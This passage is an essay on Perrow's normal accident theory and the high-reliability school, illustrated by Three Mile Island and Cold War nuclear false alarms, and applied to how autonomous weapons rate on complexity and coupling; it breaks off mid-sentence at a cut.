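# Normal accident theory and tightly coupled military automation

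## Two theories of accidents in hazardous technology

Normal accident theory is an explanation of why serious accidents happen in technologies such as nuclear power plants, chemical plants and weapon systems. The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed it after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and set it out at length in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. Perrow argued that some systems combine so many hidden interactions with so little slack that they will in time have accidents nobody foresaw, however hard their designers and operators try. Rival researchers studied organizations that run dangerous technology with few accidents, and were more hopeful about preventing them.

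The dispute began with reactors and aircraft, but it matters to armed forces because they are giving computers more of the work of finding and attacking targets. Scharre (2016) applied Perrow's theory to weapons that choose their own targets in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. He concluded that militaries could make accidents with such weapons less likely but could never rule them out.

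### Complexity and coupling

Perrow starts from the premise that nothing people build is perfect. *Accidents, Normal*, his encyclopedia article on the theory, explains that designs, equipment, procedures, operators and supplies can all fail. Designers therefore add alarms, buffers and backups, which handle most failures that occur one at a time. Trouble comes when two or more failures, perhaps small ones, interact in a way that neither the designers nor the training anticipated.

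The 1984 book opens with an everyday example, retold in Psych Safety's online summary, *Normal Accidents*. A coffee pot cracks, the car keys are locked inside, the neighbor's car has a dead generator, and a bus strike removes the last way of getting to a job interview. Each failure is trivial and had a backup, and no single one explains the missed interview.

Perrow called an accident a system accident when several failures interact unexpectedly. In a component failure accident, one part fails and the effects are foreseeable, as when a dam gives way. Component failure accidents are far more common, and Perrow thought that people could prevent them. He put famous disasters of the 1980s in this class, including the Bhopal chemical release, the Chernobyl explosion and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, because designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes. The theory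 therefore covers only accidents that would still happen if everyone did a reasonable job, a narrower scope than its reputation suggests.

Two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling, make a system prone to normal accidents. Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts of a system can affect one another in ways that are unplanned, unfamiliar or hidden from operators. Perrow listed eight signs of it. Parts sit close together, so a leak in one can reach another. One component serves several functions, and all of them stop when it fails. Subsystems connect, as in a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one. Feedback loops run through the process, controls interact, and few parts or materials have substitutes. Operators must infer the state of the system from indirect readings, and they have a limited understanding of the process. Perrow called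 the opposite kind of system linear. An assembly line is linear even if it has many parts, because a breakdown in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with one near the end.

Tight coupling is a lack of slack between the steps of a process, so that a failure spreads before anyone can intervene. The process cannot wait, the steps must follow a fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and there is little to spare in supplies, equipment or staff. By Perrow's remaining criteria, people responding to a failure have only the safeguards that the designers planned, whereas in a loosely coupled system they can often find a buffer or a substitute on the spot.

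Complexity and tight coupling can occur separately. A dam is linear but tightly coupled, so its failure is easy to understand but hard to stop. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since another teacher can take over a class and a dean can reverse a bad decision the next term. System accidents are a risk in systems that are both highly complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow included nuclear plants in this group. These properties can also change over time. Air traffic control became less tightly coupled after separation rules and narrow routes put more room between aircraft.

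"Normal" refers to this built-in vulnerability, not to how often accidents occur. *Book Review*, a summary of the 1984 book for a university course, quotes Perrow's comparison: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once."

### Three Mile Island

The reactor at Three Mile Island had two water circuits. The primary circuit carried heat away from the radioactive core under high pressure, and the secondary circuit used that heat to make steam for the turbine. In the early hours of March 28, 1979, perhaps a cup of water leaked from a seal in the equipment that purified the secondary water. The moisture got into a separate control system and apparently produced a false signal, which stopped two pumps in the secondary circuit. The turbine shut down automatically and emergency pumps started.

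Those pumps delivered no water because workers had closed the valves on the emergency lines during maintenance two days earlier and had not reopened them. A repair tag hanging from another switch hid one of the two indicator lights that might have warned the operators. They checked that the pumps were running and had no reason to suspect that the water was blocked.

The core had no way to shed its heat and grew hotter. Another automatic system dropped neutron-absorbing rods into it and stopped the chain reaction, but fission products go on releasing heat long after a shutdown. Pressure in the primary circuit rose until a relief valve opened to let off steam, as designed. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and a light in the control room indicated that it was shut.

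Scharre describes that light as a malfunction. Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) gives a more troubling account, in which the light worked as designed. After an earlier failure of the same valve, the plant had installed a cheap indicator that showed only whether a signal to open or close had been sent to the valve, not the valve's actual position.

Four failures occurred within the first 13 seconds: the lost pumps, the closed emergency valves, the stuck relief valve and the misleading light. Perrow judged that operators could easily have handled any one of them alone.

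The operators found the closed emergency valves after eight minutes. They did not find the stuck relief valve for two hours and 20 minutes, during which about 32,000 gallons of coolant escaped, a third of the total. Meanwhile, they made matters worse by following their training. No instrument measured the water level in the core, but they could see that pressure was high and rising in the pressurizer, a surge tank that protects the pipes from shocks as long as it does not fill completely. To keep it from filling, they cut back the pumps that were forcing emergency water into the reactor, so less water reached a core that was already short of it. Perrow credits someone who arrived about two hours into the accident with the insight that saved the rest of the core.

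Over half of the core melted. The small amounts of radioactivity that escaped had no detectable effect on anyone's health, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*.

Both of Perrow's properties appear in this sequence. A leak in a water purifier disabled pumps that had no obvious connection with it, and the operators could see the reactor only through gauges and lights, some of which were wrong. The coupling was tight because the steam generators in this design could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or even 30 minutes in other firms' designs.

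The presidential commission that investigated the accident blamed many parties, but the operators most of all. Consultants to the regulator disagreed and traced the human errors to poor equipment design, information, procedures and training. Perrow sided with the consultants because cutting back the water became an "error" only once people understood what kind of accident it was. Experts at the reactor's manufacturer had also feared that leaving the pumps on would fill the pressurizer. After the accident, the manufacturer told plants to keep the pumps running. Following that instruction proved dangerous at another plant some months later, and the rule went back to something close to the old one.

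But a skeptic can reasonably call Three Mile Island a preventable accident, given the many missed chances to prevent it. The same type of valve had failed at least 11 times at other plants. In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had met almost the same fault and reacted in the same way, with the reactor at only about nine percent of its capacity. An engineer at the manufacturer wrote a memo asking for a warning to other plants, but the company sent none for well over a year. Perrow also conceded that people at every level of the company running Three Mile Island did not seem to have tried very hard to prevent accidents.

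Perrow's answer was that warnings stand out only afterwards. The regulator was receiving about 2,000 reports of safety-related events every year, and nobody could have known which one described the next disaster. This is a fair point about hindsight, but it does not prove that better management would have failed to prevent the accident. The claim that an accident was bound to happen eventually rests on the argument about complexity and coupling, which a single accident can illustrate but not establish.

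### Who should be in charge

Normal accident theory holds that tight coupling and complexity place conflicting demands on how an organization distributes authority. When a tightly coupled system goes wrong, someone must act at once, in a set order, and with a view of the whole system. Only the top of the organization has that view, so tight coupling calls for centralized control. Complexity calls for decentralized control, because when small failures combine in a way that no manual describes, only the people working directly with the equipment are in a position to notice and understand what is happening. They need the freedom to depart from the procedure.

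A system with both properties needs both arrangements at once, which Perrow thought difficult and perhaps impossible. He found that risky systems usually centralized control too much, which suits designers and managers, although he allowed that an immediate response from the center had real advantages. He saw no clear solution except to redesign the technology on a large scale and accept the loss of efficiency. Where the possible catastrophe was great enough, he advised making the system simpler and more loosely coupled, cutting it back sharply or abandoning it.

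In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) accept much of Perrow's diagnosis but reject his pessimism. These safety engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology object that he treats redundancy, the use of extra parts, people or channels, as if it were the only engineering remedy. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen its connections, often while still achieving the same basic goals. They also correct him on a point that matters for software, arguing that components can interact unsafely even when all of them work as intended.

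### The high-reliability reply

The rival school took shape in the mid-1980s at the University of California, Berkeley. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, names herself, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin as the founders, and says Karl Weick soon joined them. They visited organizations rather than analyzing accidents, and chose ones where accidents seemed surprisingly rare, including air traffic control, electricity grids and aircraft carriers. They called these high-reliability organizations and looked for what they had in common.

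Part of the answer was that leaders treated safety as a goal equal to performance, and people throughout the organization agreed. The organizations also kept spare capacity, so that a second person or channel could catch what the first had missed, and they trained constantly, often by simulation. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, also describes a habit that Weick and two colleagues called preoccupation with failure. Members study near-misses closely, and if nothing has gone wrong for some time, they suspect that they have stopped looking hard enough.

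The school directly contradicted Perrow on authority. Its members reported that decisions in these organizations move to whoever has the relevant expertise, regardless of rank, and that anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations. A shared culture holds the organization together. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes the result as centralized policy and values with decentralized decisions. Years of common training coordinate people who would otherwise need orders from the top, so those on the spot can act quickly without working against each other.

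This solution is attractive, but the evidence for it has a weakness. Roberts defined a high-reliability organization as one that could have failed catastrophically on the order of tens of thousands of times and did not. Dulac and colleagues reply that almost any hazardous organization still in business would meet this definition. They also doubt that these organizations had the properties that worried Perrow. Air traffic controllers, for instance, divide the sky into sectors and keep ample distance between aircraft, so they can correct a mistake before it does harm. Their good record shows that loosening a system works, but it is little evidence about the safety of systems that cannot be loosened.

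The two theories predict different accident records. If Perrow is right, care and training will reduce accidents in a complex, tightly coupled system, but some will still happen under the best management, caused by combinations of failures that nobody anticipated. On the high-reliability view, safety depends on how the organization operates. Two operators of the same dangerous technology should therefore have very different records, and the better one should be able to sustain its record as long as it maintains its practices.

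The two theories are hard to test against each other. Perrow did not say how often system accidents should occur, so some critics say that no evidence could refute his theory. He also held that luck keeps most accidents from becoming catastrophes. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 chemical releases in 20 years with the same potential to kill, but none coincided with the wind, crowding and lack of warning that made Bhopal so deadly. A record free of catastrophes may therefore reflect either good management or luck. In the best-known attempt to compare them, the political scientist Scott Sagan studied the history of American nuclear weapons and sided with Perrow.

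Williams and Yampolskiy report an attempt by Shrivastava and colleagues to reconcile the two theories by considering how organizations change over time. An organization may start out highly reliable, but over the years its staff find shortcuts and daily practice moves away from the written procedures. The organizational researcher Scott Snook named this practical drift. It does little harm until a special mission or an emergency suddenly requires all the parts to work closely together again, which people are no longer prepared to do. On this account, the high-reliability school describes the period of safe operation, and Perrow describes how that period ends. Shrivastava and colleagues also point out that an inevitable accident doesn't matter in practice if it would take longer to happen than the system will be in use.

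### Weapons that choose their targets

Perrow included weapon systems among the technologies to which the theory applies. How far it applies to autonomous weapons depends partly on what that term means, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international discussions have no agreed definition. Scharre sorts weapons by what a person can still do once the machine is running, which is the most useful approach for thinking about accidents.

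A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a person chose. The American HARM missile, which homes in on enemy radars, is semi-autonomous because its crew must launch it at a known or likely radar and it flies for only about four and a half minutes. A supervised autonomous weapon chooses its own targets while a person watches and can stop it, although that person needs time to notice a problem and work out what to do. A fully autonomous weapon chooses its own targets, and no one can stop it. Scharre's example is the Harpy, a small aircraft that can circle for more than two and a half hours and dives into a radar when it finds one. Its operators know roughly where the radars may be, but not which one it will strike.

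American policy defines autonomy slightly differently. The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. The 2012 wording, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This definition covers both the supervised and the fully autonomous grades. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, so the wording may change.

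The directive's stated purpose is to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements, meaning the use of force against people or objects that the human operators did not mean to attack. The victims may be civilians or one's own or allied forces, which soldiers call fratricide or friendly fire in the case of those forces. They may even be enemy troops, if a weapon patrolling a tense border area opens fire when its commanders had not decided to start a war.

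One of the main protections against fratricide in the air is identification friend or foe, or IFF. A radar operator's equipment sends a coded radio challenge, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft returns the correct reply. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is much harder to interpret, since the aircraft may be an enemy, an airliner without the military equipment, or a friendly aircraft whose transponder is broken, switched off or set to the wrong code.

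## Near-accidents in the control of nuclear weapons

By the end of the Cold War, no country had launched a nuclear weapon by mistake, and no accident had set off a nuclear explosion. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan used formerly classified American archives to examine how this safety record had come about, and he found many close calls that the public had never heard of.

In *The Limits of Safety*, Scott Sagan treated Perrow's theory and its high-reliability rival as competing predictions about what the files would contain. The high-reliability school credits safety to backup systems, disciplined personnel and learning by trial and error, so its theory predicted evidence of backups catching faults early, crews keeping to safe practice under pressure, and commands correcting problems once they had appeared. Perrow's theory predicted evidence of small, often banal failures combining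 in ways nobody had planned for, safety competing with other goals, and officials trying to avoid blame. Purcell's (2004) review of the book lists the main test cases as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the American missile warning system and the 1968 crash of a bomber near Thule in Greenland.

Sagan chose nuclear command as a hard case for Perrow's theory, one where its prediction was least likely to come true. Preventing an accidental war was a top political priority, the forces were well funded and strictly disciplined, and the people in charge would probably have died in any war they started by mistake. If dangerous combinations of failures occurred even under these conditions, organizations without these advantages were very unlikely to avoid them.

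Close calls in nuclear command are weaker evidence about the risk of accidents in careful organizations with simpler equipment. Nuclear command was a hard case for Perrow's theory because it had the motive, money and discipline to prevent accidents. But its technology suited the theory very well, since sensors, computers, bombers and missiles spread over several continents had to work together within minutes.

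### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Most American forces went to DEFCON 3 on a readiness scale in which a lower number means closer to war. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, went to DEFCON 2 on October 24. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, has published a list of mishaps from these weeks, following Sagan where accounts disagree. Several happened because commanders were rushing to ready their forces.

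During the Cuban missile crisis, crews at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana rushed the first Minuteman missiles into service by skipping the normal handover procedures and safety checks. When the first missile was ready on October 26, 1962, the base had no armed guards to escort the launch-enabling equipment and codes from their separate storage, so staff put everything in the silo. One person could then have launched a fully armed missile. For the rest of the crisis, technicians repeatedly took missiles off alert to correct errors and defects. There was no launch because nobody attempted one and none of the errors happened to cause one, not because a safeguard prevented it.

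The alarm at Volk Field in Wisconsin came closer to Perrow's picture of a system accident. Around midnight on October 25, a guard at an air defense center in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, in fact a bear, climbing the fence. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which automatically sounded at other bases in the area. Someone had wired the alarm at Volk Field wrongly, so the crews there heard the klaxon that ordered nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. The wiring was a latent fault, a defect that does harm only under particular conditions. A sensible rule against practice alerts at DEFCON 3 made things worse, because it led the pilots to believe that a world war had begun. Staff contacted Duluth and learned of the mistake, but the aircraft were already starting down the runway, and someone had to drive a car out from the command center to stop them.

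On the night of October 26, a U-2 reconnaissance aircraft strayed over Soviet territory in eastern Siberia. U-2 pilots had orders to stay at least 100 miles from Soviet airspace during the crisis. The flight was unrelated to Cuba and followed a new route over the North Pole, where the pilot could check the aircraft's position only by sextant, and the northern lights spoiled the readings. Soviet fighters took off with orders to shoot the U-2 down. It ran out of fuel over Siberia and glided toward Alaska, while American fighters took off to escort it and keep the Soviet aircraft out. The American fighters carried nuclear missiles that each pilot could fire at his own discretion. A navigation error had left individual pilots able to decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, and the episode ended only because the U-2 got away before anyone fired.

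Two days later, just before 9 a.m. on October 28, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported a missile that would hit the ground near Tampa, Florida, at 9:02. They had been running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a real satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. Two safeguards should have caught the mistake, but the other radars covering the area were not operating, and the facility that normally told Moorestown when to expect satellites was busy with different work because of the crisis. The alert had already gone out across all of the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian organization responsible for warning of an attack. Officers there had only minutes, and they knew the alarm was false when nothing exploded at 9:02.

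On October 26, a routine missile test from Florida had already worried the Moorestown operators until they could plot its course. Commanders then ordered that radar stations receive notice of every test launch, but the operators still had no warning about the satellite.

The United States also risked alarming the Soviet Union. At 4 a.m. on October 26, a crew at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California launched a long-range missile on a scheduled test, although the base had fitted its other long-range missiles with nuclear warheads. Arms Control Wonk (2010), a blog on nuclear policy, points out that the Soviet Union had no early-warning satellite in orbit at the time. Soviet officers therefore had one fewer source of false alarms.

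### False warnings at NORAD

By 1979 NORAD was using a network of computers under Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado to process data from warning sensors around the world. It sent the results to SAC headquarters, the Pentagon and the Pentagon's backup command center. Hart and Goldwater (1980) told the Senate Armed Services Committee in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that the main protection against error was the use of two kinds of sensor. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine, while radars track the missile itself, so whatever causes a false reading in one should not affect the other. There was little time for such checks, because a missile from the Soviet Union would arrive in about 30 minutes and one from a submarine sooner.

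On the morning of November 9, 1979, the screens at all four command posts showed a full-scale Soviet attack. Press reports said someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* still gives that explanation. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports instead that staff were using NORAD's computers to test software that simulated an attack, and the simulated data somehow reached the live warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the failure. NORAD had already requested a separate computer for such tests, but the request failed for lack of funds.

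According to documents that the National Security Archive released in 2020, the screens showed an attack by 1,400 missiles. Wright (2015) emphasizes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that it looked exactly like a real attack. It did not seem to be a local fault because it appeared at several command posts at once. But the posts were all displaying the output of the same computers, so their agreement was very little evidence that the attack was real.

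Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president was supposed to command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Officers then checked the satellite and radar data, which showed no missiles. The test data had appeared for three minutes, and NORAD needed eight to become confident that there was no attack, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. Robert Gates, a White House aide at the time and later defense secretary, wrote that the president would have had only three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

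The false warnings of June 1980 came from a faulty 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On June 3 the chip began turning some of the zeros into twos at random. NORAD's software did not check outgoing messages against the original data, and its staff had no display showing what they were sending.

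At about 2:26 a.m., SAC's screens showed two missiles coming from submarines, and 18 seconds later showed more. SAC officers called NORAD, where nobody had seen anything, but the duty controller still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The screens cleared and then showed land-based missiles. Soon the Pentagon's screens also showed an attack. Hart and Goldwater found that officers at every post recognized the data as false within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and screens at different posts showed different attacks.

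Even then, the response continued. A Pentagon officer called a conference of senior commanders to make sure everyone knew that there was no threat. Under standing procedures, that step also started preparations to launch the Pacific Command's airborne command post, which took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack. Three days later, NORAD staff deliberately reproduced the fault in order to find it. The false warnings went out again, and SAC's bomber crews started their engines a second time.

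The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, thought NORAD could have prevented the failures of November and June. Its report, *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), traced them to faulty procedures and missing software checks. By then NORAD had built a separate test center for $16 million, changed the format of its line-checking messages and installed a display of what it was sending. If the GAO was right, these incidents offer limited support for Perrow's theory, which excludes avoidable failures.

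But the order of events counts in Perrow's favor. In March 1980, after the first false alarm, NORAD's commander reported that he had put stringent safeguards in place to prevent another. Less than three months later, an unrelated fault caused the next false alarm. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Jimmy Carter that NORAD could not make the suspect circuit fail again in tests, and that some other malfunction might one day cause another false alert. Each fault was easy to prevent once people knew about it, but they found out about it only after it had caused a false alarm.

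### Petrov's decision

Sagan studied American forces, but the best-known false warning of the Cold War happened on the Soviet side. On September 26, 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the officer on duty at the Soviet early-warning center when satellite data showed five missiles coming from the United States. Relations between the two countries were dangerously bad, and Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month, killing almost 300 people. A secret 1990 American review concluded that the United States might have inadvertently put the relationship on a "hair trigger" in 1983, according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015).

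Petrov had only minutes, and checks showed that the satellite was working properly. He told his commanders that the alarm was false before he could know whether it was. He relied partly on instinct and partly on the thought that the United States would not start a nuclear war with just five missiles. Investigators later found that sunlight reflecting off cloud tops had produced the signals. No part had broken, which fits Dulac and colleagues' point that a system can behave dangerously while its components work as intended.

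It is uncertain how close this came to war. The Union of Concerned Scientists says in one place that Petrov's procedures required him to recommend a launch, and in another that they required him to report an attack. This matters because after a report his superiors would still have had to decide what to do.

### Sagan's verdict

Sagan concluded from the archives that Perrow's theory was the better guide. In his view, backups, discipline and trial-and-error learning had not made the arsenal safe, and a serious accident would eventually happen unless the United States radically changed how it kept its weapons. He thought the country had escaped disaster in 1962 through luck, the common sense of individuals, and restraint by people outside the American forces, including Soviet fighter pilots.

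In a closing passage that Milan quotes in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Sagan wrote that political leaders had asked commanders to do the impossible by demanding forces that could attack at any moment and would never have a serious accident. He did not accuse the military of incompetence, and wrote that the commanders had done this "with less success than we knew" but "with more success than we should have reasonably expected."

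The last part is a concession to the high-reliability school. Around the time of the Cuban crisis, SAC's bombers flew about 20 million miles on airborne alert without a reported accident. The test also had a weakness, since Perrow's theory gave Sagan no expected accident rate to compare with the commands' record. The school also objected that Sagan had not tested its actual views. Two of its founders, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin, argued with Sagan and Perrow in a 1994 journal symposium over whether Sagan's book had stated the school's theory correctly.

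### What later records changed

Records that became public after 1993 have mostly lengthened the list of close calls. The National Security Archive's 2012 release disclosed a third false alert in the spring of 1980, a minor one on May 28. The Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) added detail about an alarm in October 1979. A radar had detected part of an old rocket falling out of orbit, and the Pentagon called William Odom, military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report a submarine-launched missile off Oregon. Odom told Brzezinski that the call had made him wonder how to use the four or five minutes he had left.

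A more serious incident occurred during the American blockade of Cuba in 1962, when US destroyers attacked Soviet submarines without knowing that they carried nuclear torpedoes. According to a report that emerged only in 2002, one captain ordered his crew to prepare such a torpedo, and another officer talked him out of it. The cryptographer Martin Hellman cites the episode as evidence of risk in a chapter on nuclear deterrence (Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*). If the report is accurate, one of the most dangerous moments of the crisis was missing from the American records Sagan relied on.

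Historians have also corrected the date of a famous false alarm. In his memoirs, Gates described how Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 incoming missiles, then called again to say that there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning Carter when he learned in a third call that it was a false alarm. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dated this to November 1979, but that alarm began at 8:50 in the morning, and Kimball (2019) dates the call to June 3, 1980. The June date fits a call at three in the morning much better, and 2,200 is the sort of number that a chip turning zeros into twos would produce. Gates blamed an exercise tape, which was the explanation for the November alarm, so he may have conflated the two events.

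### Whether the safeguards failed or held

People who agree on the facts of these episodes still disagree about what they show. Hart and Goldwater regarded the events of June 1980 as a success because people had judged the data correctly when the electronics failed, and in that sense "the total system worked properly." Brown assured Carter that human safeguards left no chance of any irreversible action. But GAO officials told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions."

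The volume of warnings supports the senators to some extent. From January 1979 to June 1980, duty officers held 147 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America. They referred only four incidents to more senior commanders: the falling rocket, the test data, the faulty chip and a Soviet training launch. Odom (1980) told Brzezinski in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the possible impact area of that launch included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. None of the four led to the final kind of conference, which would have included the president. This screening worked many times, and a list of famous alarms leaves out its routine successes.

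Sagan replied, according to the National Security Archive's summary, that the circumstances had been favorable. Officers might have reacted very differently if the false data had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious confrontation with Moscow. Soviet officers could also have detected the American alert and raised their own, which American officers might then have taken as confirmation of an attack. When reporters asked the Pentagon about such a chain reaction in 1980, an official could say only that he hoped the Soviet Union had safeguards as good as the American ones.

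A near-miss is better evidence of safety if a planned safeguard stopped it and would probably do so again. By that standard, the alarms of 1979 and 1980 count partly in the system's favor, because the independent sensors worked as designed. The Moorestown alarm counts against the system, because the overlapping radars were off and officers had to wait to see whether an explosion would occur, which it did not. At Volk Field the telephone worked, but someone had to improvise and drive out by car to stop the aircraft.

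Petrov's case is harder to classify. Under Sagan's argument, his decision would count as luck, since another officer might have followed the procedure. A high-reliability theorist could answer that well-run organizations rely on sound judgment by the person closest to the problem. That answer would be convincing if the Soviet command had trained its officers to question the satellite warnings. Its procedures favored trusting them, so Petrov deserves more of the credit than the organization does.

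Hellman tries to estimate the risk of nuclear war from near-misses. He compares each year since 1955 to a coin toss in which heads means nuclear war, and when he wrote, there had been 66 tails in a row. That record alone is weak evidence of how large the risk is. If the risk were 1 percent a year, the chance of 66 years without nuclear war would be 0.99 to the power of 66, or about 52 percent. If the risk were one in 100 million a year, the chance would be almost 100 percent. The record therefore favors the smaller risk by only about two to one, although the two risks differ by a factor of a million.

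Hellman estimates the risk of nuclear war by studying the partial failures that could have led to one. He draws an analogy with the Concorde, a supersonic airliner that had no fatal accidents until July 2000, when a tire burst, debris pierced a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire and the aircraft crashed. Before then, Concorde tires had failed at least ten times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of the Concorde failures had pierced a tank. Anyone who had studied these partial accidents could have seen the danger before the crash. Applying the same reasoning to nuclear crises, Hellman puts the risk of a major nuclear war at roughly 1 percent a year. At that rate, a child born today would more likely than not experience a nuclear war during a lifetime of about 85 years.

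The method is sound, but the numbers are much less certain than in the Concorde case, where engineers had counts of burst tires and pierced tanks. Hellman suggests a 25 percent chance that the submarine torpedo would have been used, because one of the two officers involved wanted to fire it. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's list shows how much depends on such guesses. If each of 20 mishaps had a 1 in 100 chance of leading to war, the chance of surviving them all would be 82 percent. If the chance was 1 in 10, the chance of surviving just seven would be below 50 percent. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, or whether the same figure could apply in both calm periods and crises.

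Hellman thinks that the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably accounted for more than a tenth of the total risk since 1955. If so, the alarms of 1979 and 1980 are a poor guide to the danger, because the safeguards that worked then did not have to work during a confrontation like the one in 1962.

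## Where autonomous weapons fall on complexity and coupling

Perrow had marked nuclear command as accident-prone before Sagan searched the archives. He plotted technologies on a chart whose horizontal axis runs from linear to complex interactions and whose vertical axis runs from loose to tight coupling. He put nuclear plants, nuclear weapons and military early warning in the upper right corner, where system accidents are the danger. Dams are at the upper left, assembly lines at the lower left and universities at the lower right.

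The lower right also includes "military adventures." A campaign is complicated, but a commander can often wait, change the plan or send a different unit. The weapons used in the campaign may not allow any of this. The chart has no entry for autonomous weapons, and a single entry would not be enough, because a homing missile and a networked force differ widely on both axes.

### Six weapons on the chart

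A weapon can be autonomous and still simple. A mine kills with nobody supervising it, but Scharre groups mines with toasters and old thermostats as simple devices whose responses are easy to predict. A weapon moves to the right on the chart when more parts, people and other machines can affect one another in unexpected ways.

The table applies Perrow's criteria to six types of weapon. Perrow did not rate them, so the entries are judgments about how each type generally works.

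| Weapon | Interactions | What people can see | Chance to correct a failure | Spare methods and substitutes | Place on the chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homing missile | Few | Little after launch | None after launch | None | Linear, tight |
| Loitering munition | Few | Little, for hours | Often none after launch | None | Linear, tight |
| Supervised ship or missile defense | Many | Symbols on a screen | Seconds or minutes | Some, mostly planned | Complex, tight |
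| Fully autonomous armed drone | Several | Little until it returns | None until it returns | Few | Between linear and complex, tight |
| Cooperating swarm | Many, and changing | The group's behavior, but not its causes | Very little | Other drones | Complex, tight in timing only |
| Force-wide network | Most of all | Data that other units have processed | Depends on the pauses left in it | Many | Complex, coupling varies |

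A homing missile, like a dam, is tightly coupled but mostly linear. Launch, search, steering and detonation follow in a fixed order, and nobody can substitute a part or switch methods halfway through. The missile steers by feedback, which Perrow lists as a sign of complexity, but engineers understand this loop well. If the seeker fails, the missile misses or hits something else nearby, and the cause is easy to understand. A loitering munition like the Harpy has much the same structure, but it stays in the air far longer and may meet more things its designers did not anticipate.

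A supervised defense is closer to the complex end. One radar may have to search the sky, track targets and guide interceptors, while the computers take in IFF replies and reports from other units. The crew must infer what is happening from a display. Coupling is tight even though a person can halt the system, because an incoming missile leaves little time to act. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, reports that giving machines more autonomy in aerospace sometimes increased the operator's mental workload. Operators also struggled to understand what the machine was doing when they had to step in quickly.

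A recoverable drone that searches for targets must navigate, identify objects, choose when to fire and return home, and a fault in one function can disturb the others. Its software may also be hard to understand. Scharre describes an experiment in which image-recognition networks labeled abstract wavy lines as animals or other objects with more than 99.6 percent confidence. Such software meets Perrow's criterion of limited understanding even in a machine with few parts.

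Swarms are the hardest autonomous weapons to place on the scales of complexity and coupling. Firstpost, an Indian news outlet, relays a 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report that three Ukrainian drones flew toward a Russian position, set the timing of their strike among themselves and attacked without direct human intervention. Each drone in a swarm reacts to the others, which creates feedback loops that an operator cannot see. The timing is tight, but a swarm has a kind of slack that a missile lacks, because another drone can take over from one that fails.

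Perrow came to think that this kind of slack mattered. When the year 2000 arrived, many computers failed because of the way they stored dates, but the failures stayed isolated. He concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people believed. He wrote that his theory suited single, hard-wired systems and that a web with many alternative pathways might be more resilient. A swarm could have this resilience, as long as its members do not all react the same way to the same false signal.

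A force-wide network is the most complex of the six. Its coupling depends on how much delay and checking its designers allow between a sensor's report and a weapon's response.

### How much harm a failing weapon can do

The chart rates systems by how prone they are to normal accidents and leaves out how bad the accidents would be. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, consider this a basic flaw. They argue that a bakery can have complex interactions and still be at little risk of an explosion, so any comparison of likelihoods must first answer the question "likelihood of what?" The objection matters for weapons because the harm they can do varies enormously. Robert Williams, in the 2021 master's thesis *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, argues that lethal autonomous weapons make normal accidents more dangerous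 mainly because they can do far more harm than most machines, even if they fail in the same ways.

Scharre's study supplies a measure that the chart lacks. He defines damage potential as the harm a weapon could do between the moment it starts to fail and the moment a person can correct it. It depends on five things:

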